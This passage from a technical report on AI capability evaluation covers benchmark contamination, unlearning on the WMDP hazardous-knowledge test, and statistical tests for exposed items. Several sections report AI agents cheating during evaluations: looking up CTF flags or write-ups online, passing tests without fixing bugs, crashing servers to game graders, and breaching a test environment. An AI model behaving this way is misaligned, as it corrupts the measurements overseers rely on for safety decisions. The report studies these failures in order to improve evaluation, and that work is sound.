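Lee and colleagues also told D-CIPHER not to use any pre-trained knowledge of the challenge. GPT-4.1 and Gemini then solved a combined 35 of 360 (9.7%), down from 49 (13.6%). They take this as a sign that part of the original score came from remembered solutions. The evidence is weak, because the models may not have followed the instruction, or may have also held back general security knowledge. The 3.9-point drop is also smaller than the 4.7-point margin of error for two independent samples, though the margin is probably narrower here because both runs used the same challenges.

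Models are less likely to have seen the solutions to a live competition than those to an old benchmark, but scores from live competitions are hard to compare over time. Once a competition ends, its solutions begin to circulate, so the next model must be tested on different challenges. If it scores lower, the challenges may have been harder.

*Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI systems that test networks for weaknesses, describes contamination as prevalent across the field's benchmarks. Peng, Li and colleagues used challenges from the security company XBOW in their own experiments to minimize contamination. But those challenges date from 2024, and some of the models tested came out in 2026, so the set offers less protection against contamination than a live competition.

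### Answers found during the test

Run-time contamination can affect even challenges written after a model's training ended. Web search made little difference when Zhang, Perry and colleagues gave it to two models in 2024, but later models search much more effectively. With search, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved eight Cybench tasks instead of seven, and GPT-4o solved six instead of seven.

In late 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published a review of its own past evaluations. There were too many logs for people to read, so CAISI used language models to check them for signs of cheating (*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*). People then confirmed each successful case. In their overview of the review, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it is built.

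| Benchmark | Tasks | How the model cheated | Confirmed successes | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 | Found the flag or a walkthrough online | GPT-5: 3; o3: 1 | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 498 | Looked up a newer version of the code | o3: 2 | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 498 | Passed the tests without properly fixing the bug | o4-mini: 5 | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | 15 | Crashed the server without using the intended vulnerability | Several models | 4.8% |

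Looking up a flag or a newer version of the code is run-time contamination. In the other two rows, the model exploited the automatic grader without obtaining an answer, which CAISI calls grader gaming. Both behaviors add successes that do not measure the intended skill.

The percentages are lower bounds, because the review may have missed cases. They are also averages over models of very different ability. Four cases at 0.3% imply roughly 1,300 Cybench logs, but CAISI identified only GPT-5 and o3 as having found solutions online. The other models included Claude Opus 4, GPT-4o and DeepSeek's R1. GPT-5 was the newest of the OpenAI models and had the most cases, so an average that includes older models probably understates the rate for the next model.

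Agents can find answers even without internet access. CAISI found that agents had discovered one Cybench flag in a configuration file accidentally left within their reach. It also found many failed attempts to cheat, and in one analysis every model tried unsuccessfully to guess at least one Cybench flag from clues in the task.

The effect can be large when an agent searches routinely. Lee and colleagues added web search to D-CIPHER and instructed it to begin each challenge with a search, as human competitors often do. Its successes on NYU CTF Bench rose from 68 to 130 of 540 combinations of model and challenge (12.6% to 24.1%). They found 71 cases of cheating in the logs. The agent copied a flag in 63 of them and used a write-up in the other 8. These 71 cases could account for the whole increase of 62 successes, although the agent might have solved some of those challenges without cheating.

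The problem has continued with newer models. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes 2026 tests in which all five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried shortcuts or forbidden actions; GPT-5.4 did so at a rate of 14.1%. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI models breached their test environment in July 2026 to cheat on a cyber evaluation.

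### How two or three invalid successes move the interval

Suppose a model attempts each of 40 tasks once and solves 20. The evaluator then finds that the model looked up two or three of the flags, and marks those tasks as failures. The table gives 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals, which use exact binomial probabilities, for this model and for a weaker one that solved three tasks.

| Reported successes | Invalid | Remaining successes | Score | 95% interval |
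|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 50.0% | 33.8% to 66.2% |
| 20 | 2 | 18 | 45.0% | 29.3% to 61.5% |
| 20 | 3 | 17 | 42.5% | 27.0% to 59.1% |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 7.5% | 1.6% to 20.4% |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.5% | 0.1% to 13.2% |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% to 8.8% |

For the stronger model, each invalid success moves the score by 2.5 points and the bounds by about the same amount. This shift looks small next to the width of the interval, but it can change a decision. If the threshold is 30%, the original interval lies entirely above it, but the interval with two fewer successes includes it. For the weaker model, removing all three successes cuts the upper bound by more than half. If the threshold is 10%, only the corrected upper bound falls below it.

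The effect of CAISI's three GPT-5 cases on the score depends on how many times CAISI ran each task, which varied between models. Three cases would raise the score by 7.5 percentage points with one attempt at each of the 40 tasks, but by 0.75 points with ten attempts at each.

Marking a looked-up flag as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved the task without help. If the model looked up three of its 20 flags, it would have solved between 17 and 20 tasks without help. An evaluator can allow for this by combining the lower bound for 17, which is 27.0%, with the upper bound for 20, which is 66.2%. The resulting interval has at least 95% coverage whichever number is right, provided that the evaluator has found every invalid success. To rule out a dangerous capability, the evaluator should use the upper bound of 66.2%, which counts all three looked-up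 tasks as solved.

Repeating only the affected tasks without internet access, to avoid this uncertainty, can bias the score upward. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving any task unaided. When it gets stuck, it looks for the flag half the time and always finds it. Its expected score is 40% + 30% = 70%. Marking the looked-up flags as failures gives the correct score of 40%. Repeating only those tasks offline gives 40% + 0.3 × 40% = 52%, because the model gets a second chance at tasks it has already failed.

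The opposite happens if the model starts a random half of the tasks by searching online. Marking the looked-up flags as failures then gives only 20%, while repeating those tasks offline gives the correct 40%. It may be possible to tell from the logs which pattern is closer to the truth, but it is safer to repeat the whole test offline, which is usually practical with only 40 tasks.

An evaluator who removes web access, however, may underestimate what the model could do against a new target that has no write-up. Human hackers look up techniques on the web, and a person misusing a model would too. With unpublished challenges, the evaluator can leave web access on without also supplying the answers.

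### Why a clean run does not vouch for a later one

Run-time exposure can change between two runs of the same model version on the same task, while training-time exposure is fixed for that version. Run-time exposure depends on whether the network is open, whether a write-up is still online, which files the model can reach and whether it searches for a solution.

An interval calibrated on an offline run can fail if the model has internet access in the next run. Suppose a model solves 17 of 40 tasks offline, which gives a 95% prediction interval of 8 to 26 successes on 40 new tasks of the same kind. If the new run has internet access and the model looks up half of the flags it would otherwise miss, its expected number of successes is 17 + 11.5 = 28.5, above the top of the interval. Even if the tasks are exchangeable, the results are not, because the model could look up answers only in the second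 run.

As with training-time exposure, the predicted score will be too high if the model had access to answers only in the calibration run.

Finding no cheating in the logs of 40 calibration attempts is weak evidence that cheating is rare, even for the same model and set-up. At 95% confidence, the true rate of successful cheating could be as high as 7.2%, because a rate of 7.2% would still produce no cases in 40 attempts 5% of the time. At that rate, the next 40 attempts would contain about three invalid successes on average. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the review would have caught every case.

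Once the model or environment changes, the earlier logs provide no statistical guarantee. The evaluator may not know that the environment has changed. OpenAI describes a case that the evaluation company Irregular reported to it in July 2026. In CTF tests, OpenAI's models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the public internet. An evaluator who relied on the written description of the setup would have wrongly treated those runs as offline.

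Each run therefore needs its own log review and its own checks of network access and leftover files. NIST found that models that review logs were better at spotting shortcuts when given the intended solutions. Publishing the solutions for this purpose would make both kinds of contamination more likely, so NIST suggests that benchmark developers share them only on request.

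## The WMDP hazardous-knowledge test: when training lowers the score

Access to a hacking challenge's solutions raises a model's score, but training can also lower a score. Developers sometimes train a model to remove dangerous knowledge, then test it on the same benchmark that supplied the training target. If the training affects the benchmark's questions more than the underlying knowledge, the score will be too low. Inflated scores, like those on GSM8K, are at least an error on the side of caution, whereas a score that is too low can place a dangerous model below a safety threshold.

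### A test that is also a training target

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of 4,157 four-option questions that cost over $200,000 to develop. The questions are meant to measure hazardous knowledge and to give researchers a target for unlearning, which means training a model to lose particular knowledge. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) counts 3,668 questions in the current version, more than half of them (1,987) in cybersecurity.

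Because WMDP is public, its writers left out truly dangerous information and asked about knowledge that leads up to it, resembles it or is a component of it. Li and colleagues argue that low-scoring models "likely lack the knowledge needed to help with malicious use". That inference is reasonable for a model with ordinary training, but weaker if the developer has trained the model to lower its score on the test.

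Unlearning usually starts from two collections of text, a forget set with the knowledge to remove and a retain set with knowledge to keep. The developer adjusts the model to minimise

forget loss + λ × retain loss,

where λ sets how strongly to protect the other knowledge. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, sort twelve methods into three families by how they define the forget loss. Some push the model's predictions on the forget set away from those of the original model. Others scramble its internal activations; the best known of these, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), steers them towards a random vector. The third family trains the model to reply that it doesn't know.

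WMDP comes with collections of biology and cybersecurity texts to use as forget sets, but some researchers use the test questions themselves. *EvoMU* (2026) and *GROM* (2026) use the biology part of the test, WMDP-Bio, as the forget set and measure success by the drop in accuracy on it. This is training-time contamination, since the test items are in the training data, but here the training lowers the score. The drop is weak evidence of how the model would do on new questions about the same facts.

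### How a score can fall further than the knowledge

An unlearned model may react to particular words. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, took questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU and replaced one wrong option in each with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the unlearning data. The original model generally did better after the change, presumably because the odd option was easy to rule out. The accuracy of a model unlearned with RMU dropped by 28%, although the questions were harmless and their correct answers unchanged.

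The forget set may also not cover the test questions. *SHRED* (2026) searched WMDP's forget sets for long keywords from the correct answers. It found at least one keyword for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidental. If unlearning the cybersecurity texts lowers the score on those questions to near chance, much of the drop probably comes from general disruption of the model's abilities on the topic.

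The format of the unlearning text also matters. Deeb and Roger (2024) tried several formats in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* One common method, which raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set, worked best when the unlearning data and the test were both multiple-choice and the model was trained only on the answer. Unlearning with RMU carried over better from related text to the test.

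Ordinary refusal training is less likely to cause this problem on a multiple-choice test. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave two 8-billion-parameter models the WMDP questions with and without the answer options. The models refused a substantial share of the open questions, but almost never refused when they only had to choose a letter. When choosing a letter, they were about as accurate on the questions they usually refused as on the others. A WMDP score is therefore a better measure of what a model knows than of what it is willing to tell a user.

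### Removed or only suppressed

Deeb and Roger define removal strictly. Suppose a model knows that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Unlearning has removed that fact only if the final weights would be no different, apart from random variation in training, had the true year been 1949. In symbols, the mutual information between the unlearned weights U(θ) and the answer Y is zero:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0.

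To test for this, they made models unlearn a set of facts chosen so that knowing some would not help anyone guess the rest. They then retrained the models on four-fifths of the facts and tested them on the remaining fifth. If unlearning had removed the tested facts, this retraining could not bring them back. For knowledge from the original training, including a version of WMDP without overlapping questions, the unlearned models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining.

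That percentage includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 65%, for instance, 88% of that would be 57%. Guessing gives 25%, so the unlearned model would have regained about 80% of its accuracy above guessing. This is still strong evidence that most of the knowledge remained.

The result differed for invented birthdays that Deeb and Roger had taught the model shortly beforehand. Two of the three methods left a recovery rate below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached up to 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so those two methods seem to have removed nearly all the information. Experiments that teach a model new facts and then unlearn them may therefore make unlearning look more effective than it is for older knowledge.

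*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) also found that further training on unrelated text restored most of the lost accuracy, and that simple rewording could restore some of it. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) classifies most gradient-based methods as suppressing the model's output, so the knowledge may be recoverable.

The main objection to such experiments is that retraining may teach the model something new. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on questions about some fictional authors, and its accuracy rose on questions about others it had never encountered, presumably because it had learned patterns in how the questions were written. Deeb and Roger reduce this problem by giving the original model the same retraining, but an unlearned model could still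 regain an ability to guess well along with its knowledge.

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) provides some evidence of this. An attempt to restore a model's knowledge raised its accuracy on 21 of 28 cybersecurity questions. The correct option was the longest in 11 of those 21 questions, but in only one of the other seven. With so few questions, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in that direction about 9% of the time.

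How an evaluator reads the answer can also change the conclusion. After one attempt to restore an unlearned model's biology knowledge, Feng and colleagues measured 53.9% accuracy by taking the most probable letter and 26.3% by marking the text the model wrote. Fan and colleagues found that multiple-choice accuracy often overstates how well unlearning has worked, so multiple-choice scoring can bias the result in either direction. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) extends WMDP to test whether the information can still be extracted and whether the model still answers harmless questions on neighbouring subjects.

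The evidence suggests that most methods applied after training suppress hazardous knowledge rather than remove it, though it is unclear how much survives. An evaluator who wants to rule out a danger therefore cannot assume that the knowledge is gone.

### An upper bound below the true rate

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) lowers a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the cybersecurity questions by redirecting its activations as it runs, without changing any weights. Accuracy falls from 43.1% to 26.5%, and the MMLU score drops by less than a point. With 1,987 questions, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the lower score is about 28%. That bound is correct for the model with the redirection on, but anyone who has the weights can switch it off and get 43.1%.

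The same error can occur between two sets of questions. Suppose a model can answer 55% of new chemistry questions, but training against a 408-question test has cut its accuracy to 30% on some of the test's questions. As with leaked questions, the expected score is a weighted average of the two rates, but here the affected questions lower it. The table shows the effect on a one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound if the affected questions are otherwise typical.

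| Share of questions affected | Expected score | Typical upper bound | Chance that the bound covers the true 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55% | 59% | 95% |
| 10% | 52.5% | 57% | 75% |
| 20% | 50% | 54% | 36% |
| 40% | 45% | 49% | 1% |
| 100% | 30% | 34% | Practically 0% |

If the safety threshold is 50%, the model should count as exceeding it. An evaluator who uses the upper bound would wrongly place it below the threshold in about one in 10,000 tests if no questions were affected, and in 61% of tests if 40% of the questions were affected. In the second case, a longer test makes the error more likely, as it does with leaked questions.

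An evaluator who knows that at most a fraction ε of the questions is affected can correct the bound. In the worst case the model gets every affected question wrong, so the true rate is at most U/(1 − ε), where U is the uncorrected upper bound. With U = 49% and ε = 40%, the corrected bound is 82%. If accuracy on the affected questions cannot fall below the 25% expected from guessing, the bound improves to

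(U − 0.25ε)/(1 − ε) = 65%.

Both corrected bounds are above the true 55%, but neither rules out that the model exceeds the threshold. If the developer has trained against the whole subject, every question may be affected, and the test gives no upper bound below 100%.

The assumption about guessing can also fail. Some of Doshi and Stickland's unlearned models scored far below 25% on WMDP, partly because they often did not choose any option. When models unlearned by one of the two methods did choose, their accuracy was much higher than their overall scores.

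A very low score is therefore a warning sign. A model that guessed at random would score between about 22.6% and 27.4% on WMDP-Bio in 95% of tests. A model that scores well below that range is either failing to answer or avoiding correct options, which it could not do reliably without some information about them. A score near 25% does not show that the knowledge is gone either, since *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) and other recent methods are designed to produce scores close to chance.

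### Keeping the knowledge out of the training data

A low score is accurate if the model never learned the material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025; presented at ICLR 2026) by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Each model had the same design and trained on 550 billion tokens (word fragments), but the researchers filtered the text differently.

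The strong filter removed every document that contained at least two of 6,178 listed terms, such as the names of viruses and laboratory methods. It removed 8% to 9% of documents. The weak filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens. For the last 50 billion, it passed the flagged documents to a classifier, which kept some of them. Filtering added less than 1% to the total computation.

The table gives accuracy on WMDP-Bio and MMLU. Guessing would give about 25% in every column.

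| Training data | All 1,273 WMDP-Bio questions | 405 shortcut questions | Other 868 questions | Fill-in version | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 53% | 73% | 43% | 36% | 45% |
| Strong filter | 40% | 49% | 35% | 24% | 43% |
| Weak filter | 41% | 57% | 34% | 27% | 45% |

Shortcut questions are those a model can answer from the options alone. O'Brien and colleagues found them by showing three larger models the options without the question. All three chose correctly on 405 questions, compared with about 20 expected from random guessing. Memorised answers are an unlikely explanation, because one of the models had a reported training cutoff before WMDP's release. Always picking the longest option scores 46% on the full test.

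The fill-in version avoids shortcuts by not showing the options. The evaluator calculates the probability the model assigns to each of the four answer texts after the question, adjusts for length, and counts the most probable one as the model's answer. Only 1,076 questions can be used this way, because the others make no sense without the options.

Shortcuts make the full test hard to interpret. The strong filter reduced correct answers by about 170, and more than half of that loss was on the shortcut questions, which make up less than a third of the test. The filtered model's score of 40% looks well above guessing, but the same model does no better than chance on the fill-in version. A model can therefore score too high without having seen the test, and part of a drop in score can come from getting worse at guessing.

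O'Brien and colleagues checked whether the filtered models merely lacked practice with multiple-choice questions. They trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on almost 99,000 examples in that format. Both gained about two points on the 868 questions without known shortcuts, and the gap between them stayed at about ten points.

Further training also distinguished filtering from suppression. Training on ordinary encyclopaedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's activations on dangerous topics, but did not raise the filtered models' scores. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on text about the hazardous topics, far more than earlier safeguards had withstood. Together with the fill-in results, this is good evidence that the filtered models really lack the knowledge.

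Adding false information worked less well. When O'Brien and colleagues added documents with deliberate biological errors to the training data, the filtered models' scores often rose. The researchers suspect the documents made the models more familiar with biological language, which helped the models guess.

Even a real loss of knowledge can be narrower than the drop in score suggests. O'Brien and colleagues drew the filter's blocked terms from WMDP's own collection of biology papers, which includes the sources of some test questions. The filter may therefore have removed the biology that WMDP tests more thoroughly than other hazardous biology. Testing the models on questions from independent sources would show whether it did. The models are also far weaker than today's leading ones, which might be able to infer some missing facts from the rest of their knowledge.

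Several developers of leading models have said they filter harmful material from their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues note that none has given precise details. Without them, an outside evaluator cannot tell how closely a filter targeted a particular test.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to help write 1,000 new questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper, and tested the models with and without the abstracts. The filtered models did well when the abstracts were in the prompt. Circuit breaking reduced this ability, but no defence the researchers tested withstood further training combined with supplied text.

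An upper bound from a test without documents therefore does not apply to a model that can search the web, even if the questions are exchangeable. The evaluator has to test the model with the same access to documents that users will have.

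## Choosing unexposed items by statistical test: order tests and conformal selection

An evaluator who cannot see a model's training data can test the model itself for signs that it was trained on benchmark items. One test checks whether the model was trained on a whole benchmark, and it relies on exchangeability, as conformal prediction does. Other methods score each item separately, so the evaluator can drop the suspect items and compute an interval from the rest.

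### Testing the published order

If the order of a benchmark's items is arbitrary, a model that never saw the benchmark has no reason to prefer the published order. A model trained on the published file may have learned which item follows which. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turn this into a test. They join all the items into one long text and compute the probability that the model assigns to it, then repeat this for m random shuffles. The p-value is

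(1 + number of shuffles at least as probable as the published order) / (m + 1).

The proof uses the same ranking argument as split conformal prediction. If the items are exchangeable and the model is independent of them, the published order is equally likely to have any rank among the m + 1 orders. A clean model therefore gets a p-value of 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time, regardless of the model or the number of items.

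With 99 shuffles the p-value cannot fall below 0.01, and getting a much smaller one would take many more shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore also split the benchmark into about 50 blocks and shuffle within each. They compare each block's published order with the average of its shuffles and combine the differences in a t-test. This version can reach tiny p-values with far fewer shuffles, but its guarantee is only asymptotic: it becomes exact as the sample grows.

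To measure the test's sensitivity, Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens, mostly from Wikipedia, and inserted ten test sets of 500 to 1,533 questions into the training data. The block version of the test detected all seven sets that appeared at least ten times, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁰, and missed all three that appeared once. In further runs, it detected about half of the sets that appeared two to four times. A positive result does not measure how much the score has risen. For example, in the experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues, ten copies of a mathematics test barely changed small models' scores.

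### What the order test misses

The test can detect only training on the questions in their published order. It misses contamination if a developer shuffles the questions before training or trains on paraphrases. Mistral 7B is a likely example. ConStat and the comparison with GSM1k both suggested that its GSM8K score was inflated, but the order test gave it a p-value of 0.507 on GSM8K. The model may have seen the problems in another form, seen them only once, or trained on similar ones.

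In Oren and colleagues' tests of other models and benchmarks, the clearest sign of exposure was a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral 7B on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions. They ran 28 of these tests, not counting those on the many-part benchmark MMLU. If none of the models had been exposed and the tests were independent, at least one p-value that small would occur about 3% of the time.

Order tests can give false alarms when the published order is not arbitrary. Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, found a p-value of 0.002 for one model on PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images. BLIP-2, an older general-purpose model with no documented training on medical questions, gave almost the same result. This is probably because PathVQA groups its questions by source image, so the published order reads more naturally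 than a shuffled one.

On OmniMedVQA, a larger medical set, all five newer models preferred the published order, with p-values from 0.0001 to 0.003, while BLIP-2's was 1.000. Xu and colleagues take the low p-values as strong evidence of exposure. But if the questions were exchangeable, a clean model would be as unlikely to get 1.000 as 0.000. BLIP-2's result suggests that the order is not arbitrary here either, so the five low p-values are only suggestive and lack the test's guarantee against false positives.

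A benchmark's creators can remove this doubt by shuffling the questions before release, as Oren and colleagues recommend. If they share the test privately with a few developers, they could give each one a different random order. The order to which a model assigns the highest probability would then also indicate which copy was in its training data. The evaluator still needs access to these probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

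*DyePack* (2025) avoids that requirement by planting markers. Before release, the benchmark's creators add questions that contain trigger phrases and choose a random answer for each phrase. A model that trained on the test tends to repeat those answers. With eight markers and ten possible answers for each, a model that had not trained on the test would give the chosen answer for seven or more with a probability of about 7 in 10 million. The method cannot help with a benchmark that is already public.

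Both tests give one result for the whole benchmark, so an evaluator who finds that a model was exposed to some of the questions still doesn't know which ones to remove.

### Memorisation scores

Developers who can search their own training data often split a benchmark into clean and contaminated parts by measuring how much text each item shares with that data. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) finds that the chosen cut-off strongly affects how much contamination they report. An evaluator without the training data can use a memorisation score, a number for how familiar an item looks to the model.

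A widely used example is Min-K%++, from Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Min-K%++*. For each token x in the item's text, it calculates

(log p(x) − μ) / σ,

where p(x) is the probability that the model gave to that token after reading the preceding text. The mean μ and standard deviation σ describe the log-probabilities of all the tokens the model might have expected there, weighted by their probabilities. The item's score is the average over the lowest-scoring k% of its tokens, usually 20%. A high score suggests that the item was in the training data.

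Suppose the model gave the actual next token a probability of 20%. If eight other tokens had 10% each, the actual token was the most likely one, and it scores +2. If a single other token had 80%, the actual token scores −2. An earlier method, Min-K%, uses only the log-probability, so it would not distinguish the two cases.

These scores are weak evidence about any one item. Their accuracy at telling training texts from unseen ones is usually measured by AUROC, where guessing gives 50%. On the MIMIR benchmark, Zhang and colleagues report between 52% and 59% for Min-K%++, depending on model size. Results are better on the WikiMIA benchmark, but it separates training texts from unseen ones by date, so a score that does well only there may be detecting newer topics instead of unseen text. *Gap-K%* (2026) describes MIMIR as the harder test because its two groups are designed to differ as little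 as possible.

Performance also depends on the type of text. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) reports an AUROC for Min-K%++ of 81.5% on GitHub code and 55.1% on biomedical papers, both for a model with 12 billion parameters. The biomedical figure is probably the better guide for biology questions.

A text's difficulty also affects its score. A predictable text looks like training data even if the model has never seen it, and *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks* (2021) attributes many false alarms to this. Adjusting for difficulty helps with easy unseen texts, but *Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?* (2024) shows that it can make some hard unseen texts look like training data.

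### Conformal p-values and false-discovery control

A memorisation score has no natural cut-off, but an evaluator can calibrate one using items known to have been in the training data. Let m be the number of these known members. For a candidate item, the conformal p-value is

p = (1 + number of known members that score no higher than the candidate) / (m + 1).

A small p-value means the item looks less familiar than nearly all the known members, which is evidence that the model has not seen it. If the item was in the training data and is exchangeable with the known members, the probability that its p-value is 0.05 or lower is at most 5%. With 99 known members, an item that scores below all of them gets a p-value of 0.01.

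In *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use the opposite calibration. To find training data for purposes such as copyright claims, they compare candidates with texts the model is known not to have seen. Cleaning a benchmark requires the reverse, because failing to prove that a model saw an item is not evidence that it didn't.

Keeping every item with a p-value of at most 0.10 would not limit contamination to 10%. If 900 of 1,000 items are exposed, about 90 could pass by chance, along with at most 100 clean ones, so nearly half of the selected items would be exposed. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure corrects for this. It sorts the n p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest r for which the r-th p-value is at most αr/n, and keeps the r items with the smallest p-values.

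Suppose ten items have p-values of 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.09, 0.35, 0.50, 0.71 and 0.90, and the target α is 10%. The limits are 0.01 for the first item, 0.02 for the second, and so on. The fifth p-value, 0.04, is below its limit of 0.05, but the sixth, 0.09, is above its limit of 0.06, and every later p-value is also above its limit, so the procedure keeps the first five items. The expected share of exposed items among those kept, known as the false discovery rate, is then at most 10%.

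This guarantee holds even when the memorisation score is poor, just as a conformal interval keeps its coverage when the predictor is poor. However, a poor score leaves the evaluator with few items or none. A small calibration set has the same effect. With 99 known members, no p-value can be below 0.01, so for the 322 questions of the original Virology Capabilities Test the procedure keeps either no questions or at least 33.

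### One set of items for several models

Comparing models fairly requires the same questions for all of them, so an item must be removed if any of the models trained on it. Liu, Zeng and Wei (2026), in *Provable Joint Decontamination for Benchmarking Multiple Large Language Models*, show that running the selection separately for each model and combining the results doesn't work. They simulated 840 items and four models, each trained on a random 30% of the items, so about 76% of the items were exposed to at least one model. The table shows the contamination fraction of the selected items under three rules, including their own method, Joint Envelope Conformal Selection (JECS).

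| Target | Union of the four selections | Intersection | JECS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76.3% | 36.6% | 3.8% |
| 20% | 76.4% | 61.4% | 8.7% |
| 30% | 76.4% | 75.7% | 16.2% |

The union keeps an item if it looks clean for at least one model. Over 99% of the items really are clean for at least one of the four models, so the union removes almost no items and leaves the contamination fraction almost unchanged.

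Keeping only the items selected as clean for all four models can raise the share of exposed items above the 10% target set for each selection. About 590 items are clean for any one model, but only about 200 are clean for all four. A selection with 590 clean items can also include 65 exposed ones and still meet the target. Many of those 65 are clean for the other three models, so they pass the other filters. The errors from the four selections therefore add up in the intersection, while the number of correctly selected items shrinks.

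Liu and colleagues instead give each item a single p-value, the largest of its p-values across the models. If model k trained on the item, the chance that model k's p-value is t or below is at most t. The largest p-value is at least as large as model k's, so the same bound applies to it. This holds however the models are related.

Taking the maximum p-value makes the test valid but often far too strict. Suppose all four models trained on an item and their p-values are independent. The chance that all four are at most 0.1 is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000, though the test allows up to 1 in 10. This strictness also excludes clean items, because each needs a low p-value from every model.

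The envelope in JECS recovers some of the lost power by estimating the distribution of the maximum for exposed items. Let F₀(t) be the probability that an exposed item's maximum is at most t. Replacing each maximum with its value under F₀ would remove the excess strictness, but F₀ is unknown, so the method estimates an upper limit for it in three steps.

1. Choose a cut-off λ, such as 0.5, above which most of the items are exposed.
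2. Estimate g, the density just above λ of the maxima that exceed λ, and set F(λ) = λg/(1 + λg).
3. Below λ, draw a straight line from zero to F(λ), and replace each maximum by the height of the line at that point. (Above λ, the curve follows the observed maxima.)

If exposed items' maxima were spread evenly between 0 and 1, g would be 2 and F(0.5) would be 0.5, so nothing would change. In the example with four independent p-values, if only exposed items lie above the cut-off, g is about 0.53 and F(0.5) is 0.21. A maximum of 0.05 then becomes 0.021, which is still far above its true probability of about 0.000006, so the correction remains cautious.

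JECS also estimates what share of the candidates is exposed. The ordinary procedure allows for all of them being exposed, so a lower estimate lets JECS keep more items.

JECS can keep far more clean items than the plain maximum. In a test on passages from research papers, with 16 fine-tuned versions of Pythia-6.9B, a 10% target and Min-K%++ as the score, the plain maximum kept 9.4% of clean items and JECS kept 44.7%. With the same models and score on WikiMIA, the plain maximum kept almost none and JECS kept 0.3%. With the larger GPT-NeoX-20B on the research papers, the plain maximum already kept 87%, and JECS kept 94%.

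These figures may overstate how well the method works. Liu and colleagues created the known exposure by fine-tuning each model on the items for three to five passes, which probably leaves a much stronger trace than a single appearance in a huge training set. Contamination stayed below the target in their experiments, but an evaluator testing for ordinary pre-training exposure will probably keep fewer items.

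### Finite-sample and asymptotic guarantees

Each maximum p-value is valid at any sample size. Liu and colleagues conclude that applying the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the plain maxima also controls contamination at any sample size. But the standard proof requires the items' p-values to be independent or positively related in a particular way. The p-values are not independent, because all the items share one set of known members. Even if the single-model p-values have the required positive relation, their maxima across models may not. For n items, a stricter version of the procedure allows for any dependence by dividing the target by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. This sum is about 6.4 for 322 items, so a 10% target becomes 1.6%.

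The guarantee for JECS is asymptotic: it limits contamination as the number of candidate items grows, but contamination in a test of a few hundred questions could exceed that limit by an unknown amount. It also requires that large maxima be a sign of exposure and that F₀ be convex, meaning that its curve never becomes less steep. Convexity keeps the straight line in step 3 above F₀. Liu and colleagues warn that convexity may fail if developers have made only some of the models unlearn particular items. Such unlearning is most likely for hazardous-knowledge tests such as WMDP.

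### Finding suitable known members

Both versions need known members that are exchangeable with the exposed test items. For comparisons across models, every model must have trained on all of them. Liu and colleagues suggest looking for known members in the training portions of public benchmarks, websites that developers say they used, and the training-data summaries that the EU's AI Act requires. About 100 known members were enough in their experiments.

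Such sources exist for school mathematics but are much harder to find for a private virology test. Wikipedia articles about viruses are a poor substitute, because a model has probably seen many copies of them and may have seen a leaked question only once. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 4 for known members and 2 for exposed questions. With a large calibration set, a p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a score of about 2.36. About 64% of the exposed questions score below that, so most would pass as unseen.

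The best calibration set would be a random sample of the exposed questions, but to draw one the evaluator would already have to know which questions leaked. A developer that finds some leaked questions in its own data could use those, provided they are as familiar to the model as the leaked questions the developer missed.

### Whether the remaining items give a valid interval

Even with suitable known members, the selected items may give a misleading estimate of generalized accuracy, because some of them are still exposed and the unexposed ones may be unusually hard.

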